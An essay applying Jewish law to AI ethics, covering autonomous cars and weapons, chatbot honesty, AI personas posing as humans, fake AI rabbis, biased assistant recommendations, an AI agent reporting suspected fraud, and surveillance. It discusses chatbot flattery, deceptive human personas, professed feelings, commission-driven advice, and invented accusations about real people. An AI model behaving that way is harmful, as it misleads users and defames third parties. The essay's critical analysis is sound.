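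A common standard has its own danger, because every car with the same software will make the same mistake, whereas human drivers make different mistakes, which may partly cancel out. Abraham mentions adding some randomness to the software as a possible remedy.

### Who may put their own life first

Akiva's rule permits a thirsty man to drink his own water. Only the passenger in a self-driving car is in that man's position. The owner may be at home and the manufacturer is a company, so neither has a life at stake. They can invoke the rule only on the passenger's behalf.

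Favoring the passenger is fairly easy to defend if he owns the car, since the manufacturer built it for him. But a robotaxi belongs to the company, so neither the passenger nor the pedestrian owns the "canteen", and on Maharsha's reading Akiva's ruling no longer clearly applies. The passenger could reply, as Nevins might, that he possesses the car during the ride. However, the company also has duties to the pedestrian, whom it has exposed to danger without asking, and a twenty-dollar fare seems a poor reason to prefer one stranger's life to another's.

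Abraham cites a survey in which about 80% of people thought that cars should save the many at the expense of the few, yet almost nobody wanted to ride in a car that would sacrifice its passenger. He does not find this inconsistent, because a person can admire a sacrifice without being obliged to make it. When the law is in doubt, Abraham would let each person put his own life first. Protecting passengers also has a practical purpose, since safer cars can't save anyone if people refuse to ride in them for fear of being sacrificed.

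### The pursuer and the least force

Unlike a self-driving car, which kills by accident, a weapon is meant to kill. In Jewish law, the main permission to kill in defense of life concerns the pursuer (*rodef*), someone chasing another person to kill him. In the Talmud, David tells King Saul, who was hunting him, that the Torah permits killing a person who comes to kill you. The defender does not have to warn the attacker first.

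The defender must, however, use the least force that will stop the attack. Nevins cites the example of David, who spared Saul when he had the chance to kill him. Maimonides applies the same limit to a rescuer who could have wounded the pursuer instead of killing him.

A weapon that followed this rule would have to establish that a person was trying to kill someone and that only killing him would stop him. Soldiers can misjudge both out of fear. A robot has no life to defend, so if nobody else is in danger, it can come closer, wait, or even let the person shoot at it. The rule therefore permits a robot guard to kill in fewer situations than a human guard. The rule cannot cover all of war, because armies also attack enemy soldiers who are not threatening anyone at that moment.

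### Autonomous weapons

Military writers classify weapons by whether a person must approve each attack, can watch and cancel it, or may learn of it only afterward. Nevins rules that autonomous weapons must not use lethal force against people without human direction. He would prefer that armies not use such weapons against people at all, but he treats systems that destroy missiles or malware separately.

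He argues that a machine should not choose among human targets, because Jewish law demands very strong evidence before a court may put someone to death. He adds that enemies can hack these weapons and turn them against their owners, and that commanders may use the weapons freely if a machine makes the decision, because nobody will hold them responsible.

The last reason is hard to reconcile with Nevins's own account of agency, under which a commander who orders a machine to attack civilians is responsible for their deaths. A gap in responsibility does arise when the commander gives a lawful order and the machine picks the wrong target, because his liability is weaker for indirect and unforeseen harm. A gap also arises in international law, where a court may have trouble proving what the commander knew.

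In the later lecture reported by The Jewish Chronicle, Nevins described how armies came to give up control. Drone pilots used to watch their target on video and could call off an attack. Then each side learned to jam the other's signals, so armies equipped drones to find targets on their own. Nevins asked what such a drone would do if an armored troop carrier had moved from an empty field into a town and was now surrounded by children.

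Under his ruling, a drone on its way to attack people would have to turn back when it lost contact with its pilot, so an enemy could defeat it with a jammer. He accepts a similar weakness when he acknowledges the strategists' point that requiring human approval will put an army at a disadvantage.

Berman, a former tank commander who is not a pacifist, also opposes autonomous weapons that go on the offensive, but not fixed defenses such as surface-to-air missiles. He relies on the verse in Genesis that Hakham Tzvi used to exclude the golem from the law of murder. Berman takes the words "by man shall his blood be shed" to mean that even the killing of a murderer must be done by human hands. He adds that Jewish law requires a human to slaughter an animal for meat, and that the Bible's warriors risked their own lives when they killed.

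These sources show a strong preference for human involvement, but they do not amount to a ban. The verse is about punishing murderers, not war. The rule on slaughter determines which meat Jews may eat, and killing a cow by machine wrongs the animal no more than killing it by hand. The point about risk is too broad, because it would also apply to long-range missiles, whose crews are also far from danger.

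Navon, in *Ethics & AI*, rejects another common objection, that being killed by a machine violates a person's dignity. He calls this a category error and argues that autonomous weapons do no more damage to human dignity in war than other weapons. It is hard to see how a soldier who fires a shell from twenty kilometers away shows the victim more respect. Even if Navon is right, the objections about hacking and mistaken targets remain, since neither depends on dignity.

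Navon's *Writings* lists separate papers on dignity on the battlefield (2023) and police use of these weapons (2025). The two subjects deserve separate treatment because a police officer is normally supposed to arrest a suspect, so the requirement of least force applies to him in full. The pursuer rule would not justify a police robot's killing of a fleeing thief, however accurate its aim.

### Whether a more accurate machine would be required

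The best argument for letting machines make these decisions is that they might kill fewer innocent people. Nevins credits Yonatan Brafman, then a colleague at the Jewish Theological Seminary, with the point that using autonomous systems may be a duty, not merely permissible, if they behave more consistently than people. Leviticus forbids standing idly by while another person's blood is shed, and continuing to use a deadlier method when a safer one is available seems to violate that prohibition.

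This argument is persuasive for cars. According to Nevins, traffic accidents killed 37,461 people in the United States in 2016, and driver error causes about 90% of such deaths. If self-driving cars prevented half of the deaths due to driver error, they would save nearly 17,000 lives a year. Abraham therefore thinks governments should not wait for an answer to the trolley problem before approving these cars. Governments already allow human drivers, who do not know the answer either.

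The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes a similar case for weapons. He observes that people have a poor moral record in war and suggests that autonomous weapons, which do not panic, get tired or take revenge, could prevent attacks that break international law.

Nevins doubts that machines understand what they see. He asks whether an armed robot could reliably tell a child with an ice cream cone from a soldier with a pistol. He also recalls that when Soviet sensors reported five incoming American missiles in 1983, the officer on duty suspected an error and looked for confirmation before passing on the alarm. An automated system might not have waited. These doubts are about how well machines perform, and Nevins was writing in 2019. His objection would be much weaker if tests showed that a newer system made fewer such mistakes than soldiers do.

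Berman's reply applies however advanced the technology is. He regards fallible human discretion as an essential part of law, and cites Rabbi Shlomo Goren's teaching that decisions about the lives of non-Jews in war call for mercy as well as strict law. A soldier may decline to fire at an enemy he is entitled to kill, while an accurate machine would do so only if programmed to. Whether this mercy outweighs the lives that accuracy would save depends on how often soldiers are merciful and how often they are cruel.

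Other replies concern what happens after many armies adopt the weapons. Berman reports a warning that the weapons could start a war by accident. Some Jewish authorities give little weight to future dangers of this kind when a life is at stake now. Abraham reports a ruling by Rabbi Yosef Shalom Elyashiv that an undercover agent should save a wounded man in front of him even if this exposes the agent and prevents him from stopping later attacks. Abraham objects that a state has to plan for its citizens' future, which makes the warning about accidental war more relevant to governments than to a single soldier.

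Armies could gain much of the benefit Arkin describes without handing machines the decision to kill. A machine could be allowed to block a shot at a civilian but not to fire at a person without human approval, so each killing would require that a human approve the shot and the machine not block it. Nevins praises weapons that combine human and machine judgment in this way, such as the US Navy's Aegis system.

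This arrangement fails when a gunman is about to shoot a hostage and only the machine can react in time. Nevins lets cars act without consulting a human when the delay would endanger life. He makes no such exception for weapons, although the duty to stop a pursuer would seem to call for one. Even with that exception, the machine would have to use the least force needed to stop the gunman, and a robot accurate enough to shoot him might be able to hit his arm instead of killing him.

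## Deception, flattery and machines that pose as people

Jewish law regulates what people say as well as what they do. Its rules on speech are relevant to chatbots, which most people are far more likely to encounter than armed robots. The central rule bans *geneivat da'at*, "theft of the mind", which means giving someone a false impression, even without saying anything false.

### Theft of the mind

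The Talmud's main discussion (Ḥullin 94a), translated in Hadran's *Chullin 94*, starts with a gift of meat. Jews may not eat an animal's sciatic nerve, and removing it takes work. If a Jew sends a gentile a thigh already cut up, the gentile may think that the sender removed the nerve and gave away meat he could have eaten himself, and so be more grateful than the gift deserves. The sage Samuel held that one may not deceive people, gentiles included, though he never stated this rule outright. Others inferred it from his anger at an attendant who had paid a gentile ferryman with a non-kosher chicken passed off as kosher or, in another version, with watered-down wine.

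Rabbi Meir gave examples from ordinary hospitality. A person may not press someone to dine with him when he knows the other will refuse. He also may not open a barrel of wine for a guest if he has already sold the barrel to a shopkeeper, unless he tells the guest. OU Torah's *Chullin* explains that the guest would otherwise think the host was risking a significant loss to serve him fresh wine.

Neither host has to say anything untrue, so the biblical command to "keep far from a false matter" would not obviously forbid what they do. The ban on geneivat da'at does, because it depends on what the other person comes to believe. In a related teaching in Sefaria's *Bava Metzia 49a*, Abaye reads a verse about honest measures as a ban on saying one thing with the mouth and another in the heart.

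Rabbi Binyamin Zimmerman explains in *Geneivat Daat* that medieval commentators disagreed about what makes the false impression wrong. Rashi objected that the guest feels indebted for no reason, so the host has in effect stolen the guest's gratitude. Meiri objected to the false impression itself, whether or not anyone feels indebted. Authorities also disagree about how serious the offense is. Ritva derived the prohibition from the biblical ban on stealing, while another medieval code treats it as only rabbinic. Under a later code, the *Shulḥan Arukh ha-Rav*, the deception is actual theft when money is involved and a rabbinic offense otherwise.

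The Talmud allows some false impressions. A host may offer a guest oil from an empty jug to honor the guest in front of others. Rav Yehuda could open a barrel that he had already sold because his guest, Ulla, was so dear to him that he would have opened it even if it had not been sold.

People can also mislead themselves. Rava and Rav Safra once met Mar Zutra on the road, and he assumed they had come out to greet him. Rav Safra told him that they had not known he was coming. Rava complained that this hurt Mar Zutra's feelings needlessly, since Mar Zutra had misled himself. A person may stay silent about such a mistake but may not encourage it. In Zimmerman's example, someone who bought a gift at a steep discount need not mention the price, but if the recipient asks, he may not give a vague answer that makes the gift sound more expensive.

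### Bad advice and hurtful words

The stumbling-block verse, which limits help for wrongdoers, also governs advice. The Sifra, an early rabbinic commentary on Leviticus, takes "the blind" to include anyone who cannot see the truth of a matter. It forbids telling a traveler to set out early so that robbers will catch him, or advising someone to sell his field and buy a donkey as a scheme to get the field for oneself. The adviser could claim that the advice was good, so the Sifra cites the end of the verse, "you shall fear your God", which leaves the matter to the adviser's conscience.

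*Ona'at devarim*, wronging people with words, is the verbal counterpart of overcharging. The Mishnah forbids asking a merchant the price of something one does not want to buy, or reminding a penitent of his past. The Talmud, in a passage excerpted in Sefaria's *Fraud and Deception*, forbids hinting to people who are ill or suffering that they brought it on themselves, as Job's friends did to Job. The rabbis considered such words worse than overcharging because a merchant can return the money.

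Under this rule, a shopper who has an AI agent ask two hundred merchants for quotes wrongs them if he never meant to buy, but probably not if he plans to buy from one of them.

### Permitted untruths

The Talmud (Yevamot 65b) lets people alter the truth for the sake of peace. For example, after Jacob died, Joseph's brothers told him that their father had asked him to forgive them, although Genesis records no such request. Rabbi Natan even considered such an untruth a duty. The school of Rabbi Ishmael observed that God also altered the truth for peace. Sarah laughed at the idea of having a child when her husband was so old, but God told Abraham only that she had called herself old.

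In another passage (Ketubot 16b–17a), the schools of Hillel and Shammai disagree about what to sing before a bride. The school of Shammai would describe her as she is, since the Torah says to keep away from falsehood. The school of Hillel would call every bride beautiful and gracious. They argue that if a man has made a bad purchase in the market, one should likewise praise it to him rather than criticize it. The *Shulḥan Arukh* follows the school of Hillel.

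These permissions have limits. According to Sefaria's *Bava Metzia*, Samuel named only three subjects on which scholars customarily depart from the truth. A scholar may deny that he has studied a tractate, out of modesty; deny that he slept in a certain bed, to avoid embarrassment; and hide how well a host treated him, so that others do not exploit the host. A scholar who was otherwise truthful could reclaim lost property by recognizing it, without having to give identifying marks.

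The Talmud also warns that lying can become a habit. Rav's wife used to cook peas when he asked for lentils, and lentils when he asked for peas. Their son Ḥiyya began to reverse his father's requests when he passed them on to her, so Rav got the meals he wanted. When Rav found out, he admired the trick but told Ḥiyya to stop, quoting Jeremiah on people who "have taught their tongue to speak lies" (Yevamot 63a).

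### White lies and flattery by chatbots

Anthropic holds its model Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than the school of Hillel held wedding guests. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behavior that the company intends Claude to have. They acknowledge that many people tell white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing gift, but write that "Claude should not even tell white lies" (quoted in *Listing the virtues from Claude's "Constitution"*). The blogger Zvi approves, and thinks that with honesty "you have to go all the way" (*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*).

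OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, and describes it in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its "formal framework for model behavior". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the 2025 rules, which include "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic". The technology site The Decoder quotes OpenAI as wanting the model to act as a "firm sounding board" and not as "a sponge that doles out praise".

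OpenAI places both rules at "user level", so explicit instructions can override them. The ban on geneivat da'at is similar, because the host may open the barrel once he has told his guest the facts. A user who asks for a flattering toast knows that he is getting flattery. An instruction from the business that deploys the model does not give the user this knowledge, because he may never learn of it.

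Anthropic's approach to painful truths is close to that of the school of Shammai, at least as the Tosafists understood it. They suggested that Shammai's followers would praise a plain bride's eyes or hands if those were lovely. *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* reproduces a passage in which Claude answers a grieving person without deception but chooses "which things to emphasize and how to frame them compassionately". The Tosafists also gave Hillel's reply that praising only the eyes implies the rest is ugly. People who use a chatbot that never tells white lies may learn to read its omissions in the same way.

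There are still good reasons for a chatbot to be stricter about honesty than a wedding guest. Hillel's argument concerns a purchase the buyer has already made, so criticism can only hurt him, but people often show a chatbot a business plan or an essay while they can still change it. Everyone at a wedding also knows that guests praise the bride, so the praise misleads few people, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for an assessment usually wants one.

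The case against flattery is stronger for a model because it talks to so many people. If a million people ask it about their business plans and one in a thousand invests his savings because of false praise, it has misled a thousand people into a serious mistake. Its praise also becomes worthless to people whose plans are good, much as a scholar who lied freely would lose the right to recover his property on his word alone. The company may also gain a subscriber through flattery, whereas a wedding guest gains little from praising the bride.

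None of this permits harshness, because ona'at devarim, the prohibition on hurtful speech, covers some true statements. A recovering gambler who asks for help with a budget, for example, does not need a list of his losses. Constant disagreement does not cure flattery either. Rabbi Zohar Atkins, who is building a chatbot for studying Jewish texts, told Jewish Insider that many users are happy to hear that they are absolutely right, and suggested a "Talmudic AI" that offers counterarguments from the start. This would help a user who has not considered the other side, but a model that disagrees with everyone is no better than one that flatters everyone at helping users judge whether they are right.

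### A chatbot that people take for a human

Suppose a company's customer service chat opens with the name "Dana" and a photograph of a smiling woman, but Dana is a language model. The company hasn't said anything about what Dana is, but it has created a false impression, which is enough for Meiri to consider it wrong. Rashi's concern also applies if a customer feels grateful to Dana for staying late to help.

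The company might answer that customers mislead themselves, and cite the butchers in the same Talmudic discussion who announced non-kosher meat by saying only that meat had come in "for the soldiers". The Talmud held that gentile buyers who took it for kosher deceived themselves. This precedent might cover a vague label such as "virtual assistant", but not the photograph, which is more like putting a kosher seal on the meat.

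Even a vague label is harder to excuse than Rava's position on the road, because telling Mar Zutra the truth would hurt his feelings, whereas a notice at the start of a chat embarrasses nobody. If a customer asks whether Dana is human, the rule about the price of a gift forbids an evasive answer. Anthropic likewise does not allow Claude to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

A chatbot has no duties under Jewish law, so the offense belongs to the people who chose the name and the photograph.

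### The invented rabbi

An account for "Rabbi Menachem Goldberg" appeared on December 29, 2025, and soon had some 100,000 followers on Instagram and TikTok, according to JNS's *Many appear duped by AI ‘rabbi’ with 100,000 social-media followers*. He had a long beard and a black hat, and commenters thanked him for his wisdom. Israel National News reported that an investigation had found he was entirely AI-generated. The account sold books and inspirational packages for $19.99 to $24.99. Its videos had mistakes that a learned viewer would notice, such as incorrect Hebrew inscriptions and a Torah scroll left open to one side. The rabbi also never mentioned a traditional source.

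Rabbi Yuval Cherlow, who heads the ethics center of Tzohar, an Israeli religious Zionist organization, criticized the account in January 2026. In a joint statement with Rabbi Yaron Moshkovitz, he said that AI has "no identity, responsibility, or authority" and that presenting a system as a rabbinic voice damages public trust. NEWSru.co.il summarizes a column in which Cherlow made a similar case against a fictitious rabbi. He warned that such systems imitate rabbinic style well but misquote sources and reach false conclusions. He would allow AI as a study partner if a competent rabbi checks its output and the output carries a clear notice that it has no authority.

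Cherlow objects both to passing a machine off as a person and to using one as a religious authority. The law of geneivat da'at (deception) supports only the first objection. A prominent label disclosing that the speaker is a machine would answer that objection, but he would still reject the machine as a religious authority.

The account's owners have a poor defense. They gave the character a face, a title and a synagogue, so the visible mistakes do not show that followers misled themselves. Some followers said the videos helped them despite being machine-made, but Jewish law forbids theft even when the thief means to benefit the victim, and by Meiri's reasoning the same applies to fraud. The sales make the case worse, because the *Shulḥan Arukh ha-Rav* treats deception over money as real theft.

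Later accounts did more damage. The "Rabbi Goldman" account spread antisemitic conspiracy theories to more than 1.4 million Instagram followers before it went offline, according to Jewish Insider's *Meta removes antisemitic AI account ‘Rabbi Goldman’ after backlash* (2026), and several imitators soon appeared. Pilo's *La frode dei finti rabbini generati con l’IA porta le truffe online* (2026) reports more than twenty accounts in various languages. In one Italian video, a "rabbi" with a Ferrari apparently parked in his room sells a book on the "Jewish mental model" for building wealth. Such videos deceive buyers and, as a separate wrong, slander Jews as a group.

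### Simulated feelings

The closest precedent for a chatbot that writes "I missed you" to a returning user is the pressed invitation, in which a host urges a guest to come, knowing that the guest will decline. The offer of friendship requires nothing of the host, and according to Yeshiva.co, he hopes to be repaid in some way later. A company whose companion app professes love may similarly hope that the user renews a subscription.

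A machine's warm phrases are not always deceptive. Zimmerman notes that accepted custom sometimes allows exaggeration that nobody takes literally, and "I'm sorry to hear that" from a booking system probably qualifies. Taragin observes in *Geneivat Da'at* that flattery is an ambiguous case even between people. Custom is a weaker excuse when the claim is more personal or the user is lonelier.

If the developer does not know whether the system feels anything, a confident claim of love still misleads, and so does a confident denial, because both convey a certainty that he lacks.

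Telling the user he is talking to a machine may not be enough either. Telling the guest about the wine barrel works because it changes what he believes. But people respond to signs of affection from a machine even when they know it is a machine, which was Navon's starting point for requiring courtesy toward robots. An app that begs a user not to leave it alone tonight can distress him even though he knows it is software. Ona'at devarim fits this case better than geneivat da'at because it concerns hurt rather than belief.

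### Recommendations that serve the seller

Suppose a traveler asks a general-purpose assistant for a hotel near the station. Two hotels are equally good, but one costs $180, while the other costs $200 and pays the assistant's developer a $30 commission. If the assistant recommends the second because of the commission, the developer is acting like the man who advised his neighbor to sell a field because he wanted it for himself.

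Telling the traveler about the commission removes the false impression of impartiality, but it does not make unsuitable advice suitable. The more expensive hotel may suit him better, perhaps because it has a lift and he uses a wheelchair. Even then, on Meiri's view, the developer should disclose the commission if the traveler believes that the assistant is neutral. A hotel's own chatbot needs less disclosure, because customers expect a hotel to recommend its own rooms.

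The Sifra left the adviser's motive to his conscience because nobody else could examine it. The developer of an AI assistant can test for bias by asking it the same thousand questions twice, changing which of the two hotels pays the commission. If the recommendations change with the commission, he cannot claim that he was only giving good advice. If he sees these results and leaves the system unchanged, he also becomes responsible for the bias, even if he did not intend it.

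### Sermons written by AI

In January 2023, Rabbi Joshua Franklin delivered a sermon that ChatGPT had written. He told his congregation that it had, so he deceived no one. Israel365 News quotes him as saying that AI "may be smart" but "does not have a soul".

A rabbi who delivers an AI-written sermon as his own is probably not stealing from its author. The Jewish Link, discussing students' essays, points out that an AI system presumably owns no copyright in what it writes. But the rabbi may be misleading his congregation about himself. Rabbi Moshe Feinstein ruled that a student who copies examination answers commits geneivat da'at because, as Jewish Vues explains, he falsely claims knowledge. According to Zimmerman, Feinstein also considered it outright theft to get a job through such cheating, because a more deserving person loses the position. By that reasoning, a candidate who reads out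 an AI-written sermon to win a pulpit does something worse than a rabbi who reads one out on an ordinary Saturday.

The Jerusalem Talmud holds that a person whom others honor for more learning than he has must correct them, just as an accidental killer in a city of refuge must say who he is if the townspeople take him for a distinguished Levite. This makes it hard for the tired rabbi to argue that his listeners mislead themselves, since preachers have always borrowed from one another. If he used AI to find a source or tidy his sentences, he can accept a compliment on his sermon. If AI wrote the sermon and he only read it aloud, he should say so when someone praises his scholarship, and preferably before.

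Kalman objects to AI-written sermons even when they deceive no one. He told Jewish Insider that people in religious communities would like at least one place in their lives free of machines. Disclosing that AI wrote a sermon does not answer this objection, but it lets a congregation decide whether it agrees with him.

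## Harmful speech and intrusive looking

A chatbot can also harm people who never use it, by revealing a damaging fact about them or inventing one. Leviticus 19:16, the main verse on such speech, forbids both talebearing and standing idly by while another person's blood is shed. These prohibitions can conflict, because the second may require someone to speak.

### Lashon hara, slander and talebearing

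Jewish law forbids *lashon hara* ("evil speech"), which is harmful speech about a person, even when it is true. Slander (*hotza'at shem ra*) is harmful speech that is false. Talebearing (*rekhilut*) is carrying reports between people, typically by telling someone what another person has said about him or done to him. A clerk who tells the office that Dan once lost a job for drinking speaks lashon hara if the story is true and slanders Dan if it is false. A colleague who then tells Dan what the clerk said is a talebearer.

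Maimonides illustrates the danger with Doeg the Edomite, who told King Saul that the priests of Nob had helped David. The report was true, and Saul had the priests killed. A true remark can break the ban even if no visible damage follows (Scribe Quarterly, 2025).

The Talmud (Yoma 4b) also teaches that a person who is told something may not repeat it until the speaker tells him to. Klapper (2019), in *Facebook, Data Privacy, and Halakhah*, uses this teaching to argue that the speech laws contain an ethic of data privacy. Most software does the opposite and shares information unless somebody objects.

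### When harmful information may be passed on

The standard code on speech is by Rabbi Israel Meir Kagan (1838–1933), whom Jews call the Ḥafetz Ḥayyim after its title. He permits harmful speech for a constructive purpose (*to'elet*), such as warning a likely victim. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *When Is It Permitted to Share Negative Information?* lists his seven conditions:

1. The speaker saw the event himself or has verified what he heard.
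2. He has thought the matter through and is sure that it was a violation of Jewish law.
3. He has first tried to persuade the offender in private.
4. He describes what happened accurately, without exaggeration.
5. He intends to protect the victims and takes no pleasure in harming the offender.
6. He has no other way to achieve the purpose.
7. His report will not cause the offender more harm than Jewish law would justify.

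Someone with only second-hand information must make clear that it is hearsay, according to Chofetz Chaim Heritage Foundation's *The Seven Rules of Toeles*.

Other authorities start from the duty to protect people. The nineteenth-century work *Pitḥei Teshuvah* calls a warning given to protect others a great good deed. Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Kook compared warning someone of a financial loss to returning lost property, which is also a duty. In their view, a speaker who cannot meet all seven conditions may still have to speak.

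The two approaches differ most over unverified reports. In the Bible, Gedaliah, the governor of Judah, dismissed a warning that Ishmael planned to assassinate him. Ishmael killed him and his men, and the Talmud blames Gedaliah for their deaths because he took no precautions. The Ḥafetz Ḥayyim agrees that a listener may protect himself against a rumor without believing it. But he allows a speaker to pass on a doubtful report only if the speaker is sure the listener will take care without accepting it as true. *Ma'adanei Yom Tov*, an earlier commentary, reasons that people should worry about harm to others as they do about harm to themselves.

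The Ḥafetz Ḥayyim would leave the possible victim at risk when his conditions are not met. He borrows Rava's argument against killing to save oneself: the victim's safety has no more claim than the suspect's right not to be defamed. Rabbi Shlomo Rosner answers that the argument fails when the victim stands to lose far more than the suspect. Rosner has the better argument, since being killed is far worse than being suspected for a week.

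### Fraud in a company's mail

Suppose an AI agent handles a building firm's mail and pays its routine bills. It finds that a purchasing manager has approved twelve invoices, worth $240,000, from a supplier registered at his home address. It can't find any delivery notes.

The agent has seen the invoices, but it doesn't know whether the timber arrived. It should first check the warehouse records and look for an innocent explanation, such as a letter from the firm's owner approving the arrangement. If it still has grounds to report, it should list the invoices, the address and the missing notes. It should leave out the word "fraud", because that is a conclusion.

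The private warning is harder to apply. A colleague might persuade the manager to repay the money, but a message from software may only give him time to delete records. It makes more sense for the agent to tell whoever is responsible for investigating, who can then decide whether to approach the manager first. The agent could also hold the next payment and ask for a delivery note, as it would with any supplier. If these steps were enough to protect the firm, the Ḥafetz Ḥayyim would not want the agent to name anyone, but here they would not recover the $240,000.

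The person instructing the agent may have a grudge, such as a rival manager who tells it to search this man's mail for anything damaging. Joshua Falk held that someone who uses force to rescue a victim must not be acting out of hatred for the attacker, while the Taz, another seventeenth-century commentator, thought the motive irrelevant. The Ḥafetz Ḥayyim agreed with Falk in principle but told the speaker to force himself to have the right intention. The Taz's position protects the firm better, because the money is missing whatever the rival's motive was.

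The report should go to someone who can check the facts and stop the loss, such as the owner or an internal auditor. If the owner is the suspect, it should go to the board or an outside auditor. Sending it to the whole staff, the press or the police would expose the manager to punishment before anyone had heard his side.

The duty not to stand by falls on the people around the agent. The employer must decide in advance who receives reports of wrongdoing, and whoever receives one must act on it. An employer who switches off the reports to avoid learning of wrongdoing would have trouble claiming that he did not stand by.

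The case for reporting outside the firm is stronger when lives are at risk. Suppose the mail suggests that an engineer falsified the load tests on an apartment building's balconies, and nobody at the firm responds. On Rosner's reasoning, closing the balconies for a day is a small burden to accept to prevent a collapse. A building inspector who receives the agent's report can follow the rule drawn from Gedaliah by closing and testing the balconies without deciding that the engineer lied.

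But verification matters more with software, because software reads so much mail. Suppose AI agents monitor 100,000 employees, of whom 100 are stealing. If the agents catch 90 of the thieves and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else, they will accuse 90 guilty people and 999 innocent ones, so fewer than one in twelve of the accused will be guilty. An employer who treated each alert as proof would do far more harm than a bookkeeper who reports one suspicion in his career.

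### Invented accusations

Language models sometimes make up facts about real people. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about a new teacher, and it falsely answers that he was dismissed from his last school for hitting a pupil. A constructive purpose cannot justify this answer, because Jewish law permits harmful speech for such a purpose only when it is accurate.

The parent may ask the school about the chatbot's answer but should not assume it is true. If she forwards it to other parents without checking, she commits slander herself. The developer is also responsible if he knows his system produces such statements and does little to prevent them. A notice that the chatbot "can make mistakes" resembles the label a speaker must put on hearsay, but a listener can at least question the source of hearsay. A better safeguard would be for the chatbot not to accuse a private person unless it can cite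 a reliable source.

If the teacher did hit a pupil, a warning might protect children from him. But telling a curious neighbor about it thirty years later, when the teacher has retired, is lashon hara even though it is true. The chatbot would need to know why the user is asking, and users can lie about that. It is safer to refer a parent with a serious concern to the school or the licensing authority, which can examine the record.

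### The wall between neighbors

Jewish law also restricts what people may see. The Talmud's main term is *hezek re'iyah*, "damage by looking", and its first case is a courtyard that two neighbors own together (Bava Batra 2b–3a). The Mishnah states that partners who want to make a *meḥitzah* build the wall in the middle. The word can mean "wall" or "division", and the Talmud considers both:

- **If it means "wall"**, each partner has to build because both agreed to a wall. Exposure to a neighbor's view is not by itself an injury.
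- **If it means "division"**, they agreed only to divide the yard. Either can then force the other to share the cost of a wall, because exposure to view is an injury.

The law follows the second reading. The wall must be four cubits high, about 1.8 meters, so that the neighbors cannot see over it.

The Talmud also discusses a house whose flat roof overlooks someone else's courtyard. The roof's owner must build a parapet of the same height. The courtyard's owner can argue that he uses his courtyard regularly but never knows when his neighbor will go up on the roof, so he cannot tell when to hide.

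The Mishnah later forbids a resident of a shared courtyard to open a window opposite another resident's (Bava Batra 59b–60a). Rabbi Yoḥanan connects this rule with the seer Balaam, who blessed the Israelites when he saw them "dwelling tribe by tribe". Rabbi Yoḥanan says Balaam had noticed that the entrances of their tents did not face one another.

A neighbor can demand a wall without proving that anyone has looked, because the injury begins when he can no longer rely on being alone. Rabbi Yaakov Yisrael Kanievsky (1899–1985) explained that someone who knows others may be watching will either feel uneasy in his yard or stop using it.

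Authorities disagree about whether a neighbor who stays silent loses the right to object. In one case, a man opened windows onto a courtyard owned by partners. Rabbi Yishmael bar Rabbi Yosei told him that he had acquired the right to keep them, but Rabbi Ḥiyya told him to seal them up. Ziring's *The Unique Challenges of the Digital Age Part II* explains that Nahmanides thought silence could never establish such a right, because the harm is to people and not only to property. Looking can bring the evil eye, lead to lashon hara and violate privacy. Most authorities hold that a neighbor can lose the right to object if he stays silent when someone does something that should provoke a protest.

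Even then, Moses Isserles rules that the owner of the window may not stand there and stare into the neighbor's property, so whether someone may have a window is a separate question from whether they may watch a neighbor through it. Lerner's source sheet in *Privacy in the Internet Age* includes the same restriction.

### Other people's letters

A medieval ban on reading other people's mail is attributed to Rabbenu Gershom, a German authority who lived around the year 1000. Rabbi Meir of Rothenburg's version forbids looking at someone's letter to another person without his knowledge. The Forward's *Does Jewish Law Permit Snooping To Prevent Terrorism?* cautions that Gershom is only the reputed author and that nobody knows the ban's original purpose. The historian Louis Finkelstein suggested that it was meant to stop private messengers from reading the letters they carried. Some observant Jews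 still write the ban's initials on their envelopes.

The wording varies in ways that matter for computers. According to The Yeshiva World's *Reading another Persons Letter*, some versions exclude letters the owner has thrown away, and others forbid opening a letter but don't mention reading it.

The ban also has exceptions. Rabbi Solomon ibn Adret, a thirteenth-century authority in Barcelona known as the Rashba, argued that its purpose was to make people keep the law, not to help them break it. He considered it a commandment for a court to read someone's mail if it finds that it can enforce the law no other way. This would support a court-ordered search of the purchasing manager's letters, but not an employer reading everyone's mail in case something turns up.

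Rabbis disagree about whether the ban on reading other people's letters should cover email. Moment's *Jewish Ethics and Electronic Surveillance* presents the argument that it should, and the reply that email is less clearly private than a sealed letter. That reply is risky, because each new kind of surveillance lowers people's expectations of privacy and so makes the next one easier to justify. An employer who scans company email should at least tell the staff. But customers and relatives who write to the staff may still not know, so notifying employees does not fully satisfy a ban on reading "without his knowledge".

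### Devices in and around the home

A doorbell camera that points at the door across a shared hallway is much like a window that faces another window. The neighbor can reasonably ask the camera's owner to turn it or mask part of the picture. If both neighbors have cameras, one neighbor's silence does not show consent. Joseph ibn Migash, a twelfth-century Spanish authority, explained that people who injure each other in this way may keep quiet only because the injury is mutual.

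A smart speaker listens instead of looking. Ziring reports in *The Unique Challenges of the Digital Age* that several authorities have extended the law of looking to eavesdropping that would keep people from living normally. The owner chose to have the speaker, but a guest discussing her divorce in the kitchen did not. She is like the man below the roof, since she cannot tell when the device is recording. A recording light would help her if it were reliable and she knew what it meant.

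### Facial recognition and inference

The law is more permissive about public streets. A person may open a door opposite his neighbor's door across a public road, because the neighbor has to hide from passersby anyway. That reason doesn't extend to a network of cameras with facial recognition, even if an ordinary street camera might seem harmless because of it. The network can list every clinic, synagogue and political meeting a woman has visited in a year. She never had to hide such a list from passersby, because someone walking past sees her enter a clinic once and probably doesn't know her name.

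Nevins mentions that facial recognition may give powerful governments and corporations more control over people's freedom of action. His example is China, which uses intelligent video surveillance to suppress the Uighurs, a Muslim population in Xinjiang, and has exported the technology. Berman (2025), in *Orthopraxy in Jewish Tradition and its Implications for Privacy Protection*, is concerned with tools that do more than identify a face, such as AI that tries to detect "hostile" moods. An accurate tool intrudes on feelings that a person has not expressed, and a guard who stops someone because of a mistaken reading is acting on something close to slander.

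Combining public facts raises a similar problem. Suppose an insurer uses a model to infer that a woman has cancer because she stopped posting her running times and joined a public fundraising page for a hospital ward. The insurer could cite Rabba bar Rav Huna's view that something already said before three people is no longer lashon hara, since word will spread from friend to friend (Arakhin 16a). But the woman never made her diagnosis public. The Ḥafetz Ḥayyim also denied this leniency to anyone who intends to spread the information further.

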